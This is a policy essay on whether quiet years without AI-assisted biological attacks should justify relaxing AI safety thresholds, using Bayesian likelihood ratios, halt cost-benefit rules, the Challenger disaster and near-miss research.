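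Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident. That is 1,000 reactor-years, so the rule of three only puts an upper limit of 0.3% a year on the accident rate for each reactor. But suppose there were also 22 near misses, twenty with a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage and two with a one-in-1,000 chance. Adding up the chances gives an estimate of 0.004 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years. That is four per million reactor-years, far below the upper limit of 3,000 per million from the accident-free record alone.

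For biology, the most useful fact about a failed plot would be how far it got. Suppose that one plot in five gets as far as laboratory work without useful AI, and three in five do with it. If the next four plots all got that far, the likelihood ratio would be 3⁴, or 81 to 1, in favour of AI helping. If all four stalled earlier, the ratio would be 16 to 1 against that. If plots repeatedly got past planning and then stopped for lack of the same equipment or skill, that would be a strong sign of latent danger.

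Nobody has the records to do this properly. Nuclear plants must report their incidents, but failed terrorists have reason to keep quiet. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a New York Times analysis, reports that Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University warned that we don't know how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, or how many people gave up because the work was too hard. Plots that get further are also easier to detect, since the plotters have to buy things, so the known cases would make attackers look more capable than they are. The method is much more practical in cybersecurity, where, as Steph Batalis told Transformer, there is a huge sample of both failed and successful attacks.

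Developers' records could supply some of the missing evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Its classifiers blocked the most worrying requests in one case and confined another user to its weakest models, but they let most of the work on toxins through because they target a narrower danger. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people meant harm. The disclosures can't show how many similar users Anthropic missed, how close anyone was to a weapon, or whether such use has become more common. The cases are therefore signs of interest from researchers with links to states, but we can't yet treat them as near misses.

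The same week, Google reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). The request is better evidence of bad intent than Anthropic's cases, but asking a chatbot is only the first step and doesn't show whether the person could have taken the next one.

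Researchers can also study latent danger by watching the missing condition. If that condition is hands-on skill, automated laboratories could eventually supply it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals and fix some equipment failures, and it worked only with DNA and related molecules, so it hasn't shown that a novice could do anything dangerous. But it suggests that progress in laboratory automation is worth watching. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and specialised biological software may have abilities in combination that tests of each one alone would miss. An uplift trial that gave novices such a combination would test latent danger directly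 by supplying the missing condition safely.

No trial can supply a missing motive in this way. If there has been no attack because hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, we can only look for changes in what violent people say and try to do.

### Signs of preparation

If there have been no attacks because too little time has passed, preparations should be under way now, and there should be far more of them than finished attacks. Righetti expects about 0.057 attacks a year with AI and 0.008 without it, and he thinks 8% of those who put in a month of work would continue for a year. If an attack takes a year to prepare, each attack implies about twelve projects that lasted at least a month, or about 0.7 new projects a year with AI and 0.1 without it.

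If investigators noticed every such project, eighteen months without one would favour the lower rate by 2.5 to 1, and about four years would bring the ratio to 10 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 by watching only for epidemics would take 254 years on the same model. But if investigators noticed only one project in ten, the ratio after eighteen months would be just 1.1 to 1. The value of this evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how good the surveillance is, which outsiders can't judge. According to Transformer, Anthropic itself has said that its understanding of who might attack and how is limited, partly because governments restrict the information.

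To tell this explanation from latent danger, we would need to find a project and also learn whether it was moving forward. Several projects stuck at the same stage would suggest that something is still missing, while projects at different stages, with some close to completion, would suggest that an attack will eventually happen.

The public evidence of preparation mostly concerns governments. Andy Weber, a former senior Pentagon official, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Even if he is right, state programmes have existed for decades, so they suggest elevated danger only if AI is making them faster or better. Anthropic searched thirty days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts,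 most of them ordinary civilian science. One search can't show a trend, but if Anthropic and other developers repeated it every few months and counted the same way, they could tell long before an attack whether the share of worrying efforts was growing.

### The evidence as of late 2026

| Explanation | Telling observation | Present state of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | People do little better with an unprotected model than without AI | Moderate support for novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory; weak for trained users and for 2026 models, which give more accurate advice |
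| Safeguards worked | People do much better with safeguards off than with them on | Some models refuse selectively, but the tests don't show that this lowers the risk, and attackers may be able to switch to open-weight models |
| Latent danger | Attempts get further than before, then fail for lack of the same thing | No good count of failed plots; automated laboratories are improving but still depend on skilled people |
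| Too little time | Projects that rely on AI are under way and moving forward | No public report of terrorists doing this; state programmes are older than the models, and the effect of AI on them is unclear |

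## Deciding whether to move the threshold

Even good evidence doesn't settle where a threshold should go. A government that thinks a capability is 30% likely to be dangerous still has to decide whether that is enough to justify a halt, which depends on what it could lose by halting and by continuing.

### The decision rule

Let P be the probability that the capability is dangerous, and H the harm that a halt would avert in an average year if it is. Let C be what the halt costs in a year, for example in medicines that nobody discovers. If the danger is real, halting gains H − C. If it isn't, the halt was unnecessary and loses C. Halting is therefore better on average when

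P × (H − C) > (1 − P) × C

which simplifies to

P × H > C

For biology, we can take H from Righetti's model, in which AI that passes his two tests adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values each death at about $8.75 million, following the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, and rounds the total to $100 billion a year. The total leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage.

Suppose someone starts at even odds between Righetti's baseline and elevated rates, and a halt would remove all of the added risk. The expected benefit of halting is then $50 billion a year. Eighteen quiet months lower the probability of the elevated rates from 50% to 49.7%, or to 49.6% with the expert panel's rates, so the benefit falls by less than 1%. After ten quiet years, it would be about $47.8 billion a year.

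Under Righetti's rates, the quiet since April 2025 would reverse this person's decision only if a halt cost between $49.7 billion and $50 billion a year. Nobody can estimate the cost that precisely. The harm is even less certain, since Righetti's range is $10 billion to $1 trillion. The next table uses invented costs to show how likely the danger has to be for a halt to be worthwhile.

| Cost of a year's halt | If the halt would avert $10 billion a year | If it would avert $100 billion | If it would avert $1 trillion |
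|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| $30 billion | Never worthwhile | 30% | 3% |
| $60 billion | Never worthwhile | 60% | 6% |
| $200 billion | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 20% |

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, which is why they buy insurance. The rule may therefore undervalue a halt.

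### Cheaper measures than a halt

Righetti's figure of $100 billion a year applies only if nobody adds safeguards. Safeguards that removed nine tenths of the added risk for $2 billion a year would be worth having even if the capability were only 2.2% likely to be dangerous. With them in place, a halt could avert only the remaining $10 billion a year, or an expected $5 billion if the capability were 50% likely to be dangerous.

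It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for adding safeguards than for halting. Righetti favours targeted safeguards, writing that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction". He compares them to seat belt laws, which made cars safer without banning them.

A halt would also prevent less harm if it covered only some developers. If attackers could get the same help from a model that anyone can download, halting work on other models would sacrifice a great deal and remove little of the risk.

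### Raising a threshold without appealing to the quiet

Suppose a government is choosing between two thresholds for halting AI development. It thinks there is a 20% chance that models at the lower level are dangerous and a 60% chance at the higher level. A halt would cost $40 billion a year and, if the danger is real, avert $100 billion a year in damage. The expected annual benefit of halting is $20 billion at the lower level, which is less than the cost, and $60 billion at the higher level, which is more, so the government should choose the higher threshold.

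The same argument could have been made on the first day, before there had been any quiet. Eighteen quiet months only lower the 20% estimate to 19.8%. If the halt cost $15 billion instead of $40 billion, the lower threshold would be right, and would stay right until the quiet had lasted nearly 40 years.

People who want a higher threshold because halting is expensive should give that reason rather than cite the quiet years, so that others can check their estimate of the cost. Their position is reasonable, but the quiet years barely support it.

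### Twenty-four successful flights

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA had flown Shuttles 24 times before without losing one. The physicist Richard Feynman described how people at NASA had interpreted those successes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report.

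Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and more than 99.9% if the managers were, so those flights favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger on the next flight favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in the loss of the spacecraft, or about 1 in 68.

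Better evidence was already available from a range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that helped lift the Shuttle. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate for such rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the rockets in the count had carried no crew.

The earlier flights had also produced warnings about the rubber seals in the booster rockets, the part that failed on Challenger. Hot gas had eroded some of these seals, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the gas had eaten a third of the way through a seal's radius. A test had suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage went a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the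 design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

NASA's standards for the Shuttle's main engines weakened too. The original rule was that two sample engines had to run for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. For the turbine blades in one fuel pump, NASA ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Some people then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman thought that engineers couldn't meet the original standards fast enough for the launch schedule, so people kept finding logical-sounding reasons to change them.

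A threshold for AI could drift in the same way if every release without a disaster became a reason to relax the next test. NASA's software team shows how to avoid this. A separate group looked for faults in the flight software as a hostile customer would, and the team took any error very seriously even though none had caused the loss of a flight. Feynman found that the team's standards had not slipped, though managers had suggested cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

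The comparison with biology has a limit. Feynman argued that unless a rocket's failure rate is tiny, a reasonable number of flights will produce near failures, as the Shuttle's did. Nobody has reported a clear near miss with AI and biological weapons, but this offers only limited reassurance because nobody has a good way of counting them.

### Why near misses make people bolder

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't.

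That could be reasonable if the near miss had taught them that the risk was low. But Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that people *felt* safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, Bayes' rule can't justify the change in their behaviour.

Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters, like members of the public, bought less insurance after a near miss, and some bought none. People who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

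How people interpret a near miss matters too. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, from an association of workplace health specialists, describes "resilient" near misses, where good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, where luck did. These are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. Someone who credits safeguards for the quiet years sees them as resilient, while someone who thinks too little time has passed sees them as closer to vulnerable.

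Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, which means that organisations often had a warning they could have used. It doesn't follow that most near misses lead to disasters, because far more of them may lead to nothing.

A simple precaution is to write down P before and after the quiet period. If someone's estimate has fallen only from 50% to 49.7% but they now want a much higher threshold, they are responding to a change in how they feel rather than in what they believe, and they need some other reason to raise it.

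People are likely to misjudge halts in the opposite direction, because a correct decision to halt would usually look like a mistake. At Righetti's rates, a halt would prevent an epidemic about once in 110 years. In all the other years, people would see the losses from halting but no benefit. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment on medical decisions, examines the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the person knew at the time.

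### Could anything show that the danger isn't real?

If eighteen months of quiet count for almost nothing, and even ten years count for little, a critic could fairly ask what would count as evidence against the danger. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false. The claim that AI adds about one percentage point to the yearly risk of an epidemic seems to fail this test in practice, because at the panel's rates it would take 190 quiet years to cut the odds that it is true tenfold. Anyone could invent a similar danger for any technology and demand a halt on the same grounds.

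The halt would make quiet years even less informative. If it works, attacks are no more likely than they would be without the capability, so quiet years during the halt have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The people who called for the halt could never learn from the quiet that it was unnecessary, even after 190 years, which would cost $5.7 trillion at $30 billion a year.

The critic is right about the quiet years, but they aren't the only possible evidence. Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. Even if she were right, the dam would have about a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years, so its survival would be only weak evidence against her claim. Her claim is still falsifiable, because other engineers can drill into the concrete and look. The claim about AI can be tested in a similar way, for example with uplift trials, which can continue on existing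 models during a halt. Quiet years are also a good test for harms that the capability would cause about once a year.

However, this reply works only if the people who believe in the danger accept the results. Suppose someone puts P at 50%, split equally between a danger from novices and a danger from trained people. If a trial counts against the danger from novices by 10 to 1, P should fall to 35%. If a second trial counts equally strongly against the danger from trained people, P should fall to 9%, the same level it would reach after 190 quiet years at the panel's rates. After the first trial, someone can reasonably say that trained people were always the bigger worry only if they said so beforehand. Someone who says it only afterwards and keeps P at 50% has made the claim impossible to refute.

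The reply fails for some versions of latent danger. If the missing condition is motive, no trial can supply it, and someone can always say that the motive will appear later. The objection therefore succeeds against a halt justified only by that possibility. Watching for a change in motive would usually be better than a halt, although it would come too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

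An end date, with new evidence required for renewal, could keep a halt from lasting forever. But if the halt ended automatically without that evidence, developers would have a reason not to run the tests that might produce it. The terms of the halt would therefore have to require the tests and specify who runs them.

### What each side should say in advance

Panjabi lists three observations that he thinks should each lead to action. The first is someone without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert. The second is someone ordering a worrying AI-designed DNA sequence from a supplier, or running it through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs these observations with independent testing of models, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening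 by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

This is more specific than most warnings, but all three observations would increase concern. People who think the capability is dangerous should also name results that would reduce their concern, and by how much. Independent testing is also a way to find out whether the first observation has happened, so Panjabi still needs to say what should follow if it has.

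Two people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how much each result should count. The table shows a pessimist who puts P at 80% and a sceptic who puts it at 20%. The ratios for the trials are invented, but the ratio for the quiet years uses Righetti's rates.

| Result | Likelihood ratio agreed in advance | Pessimist's new P | Sceptic's new P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people do three times as well with an unprotected model as with the internet | 5 to 1 for danger | 95% | 56% |
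| Trained people do no better with the model | 5 to 1 against danger | 44% | 5% |
| Eighteen more quiet months | 1.014 to 1 against danger | 79.8% | 19.8% |

If a halt would prevent $100 billion of harm a year and cost $50 billion, it is worthwhile when P is above 50%. The first result would persuade the sceptic to support the halt, and the second would persuade the pessimist to stop supporting it. Another eighteen quiet months would not change either person's mind. Both could also publish dated forecasts of harm, which would be most useful for cyber, where results arrive quickly.

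People who say the threshold was too low have the same duty. Before they raise it, they should name the trial result or the kind of failed plot that would make them lower it again. That evidence needs to be something short of a catastrophe. If investigators traced an epidemic to a lone attacker but couldn't tell whether AI had helped, the epidemic would favour danger by 7 to 1 at Righetti's rates, raising the sceptic's probability of danger from 20% to 64%. But if nothing less would change the sceptic's mind, they could learn that the higher threshold was a mistake only from an epidemic that, on Righetti's estimate, would kill about 2.5 million people.
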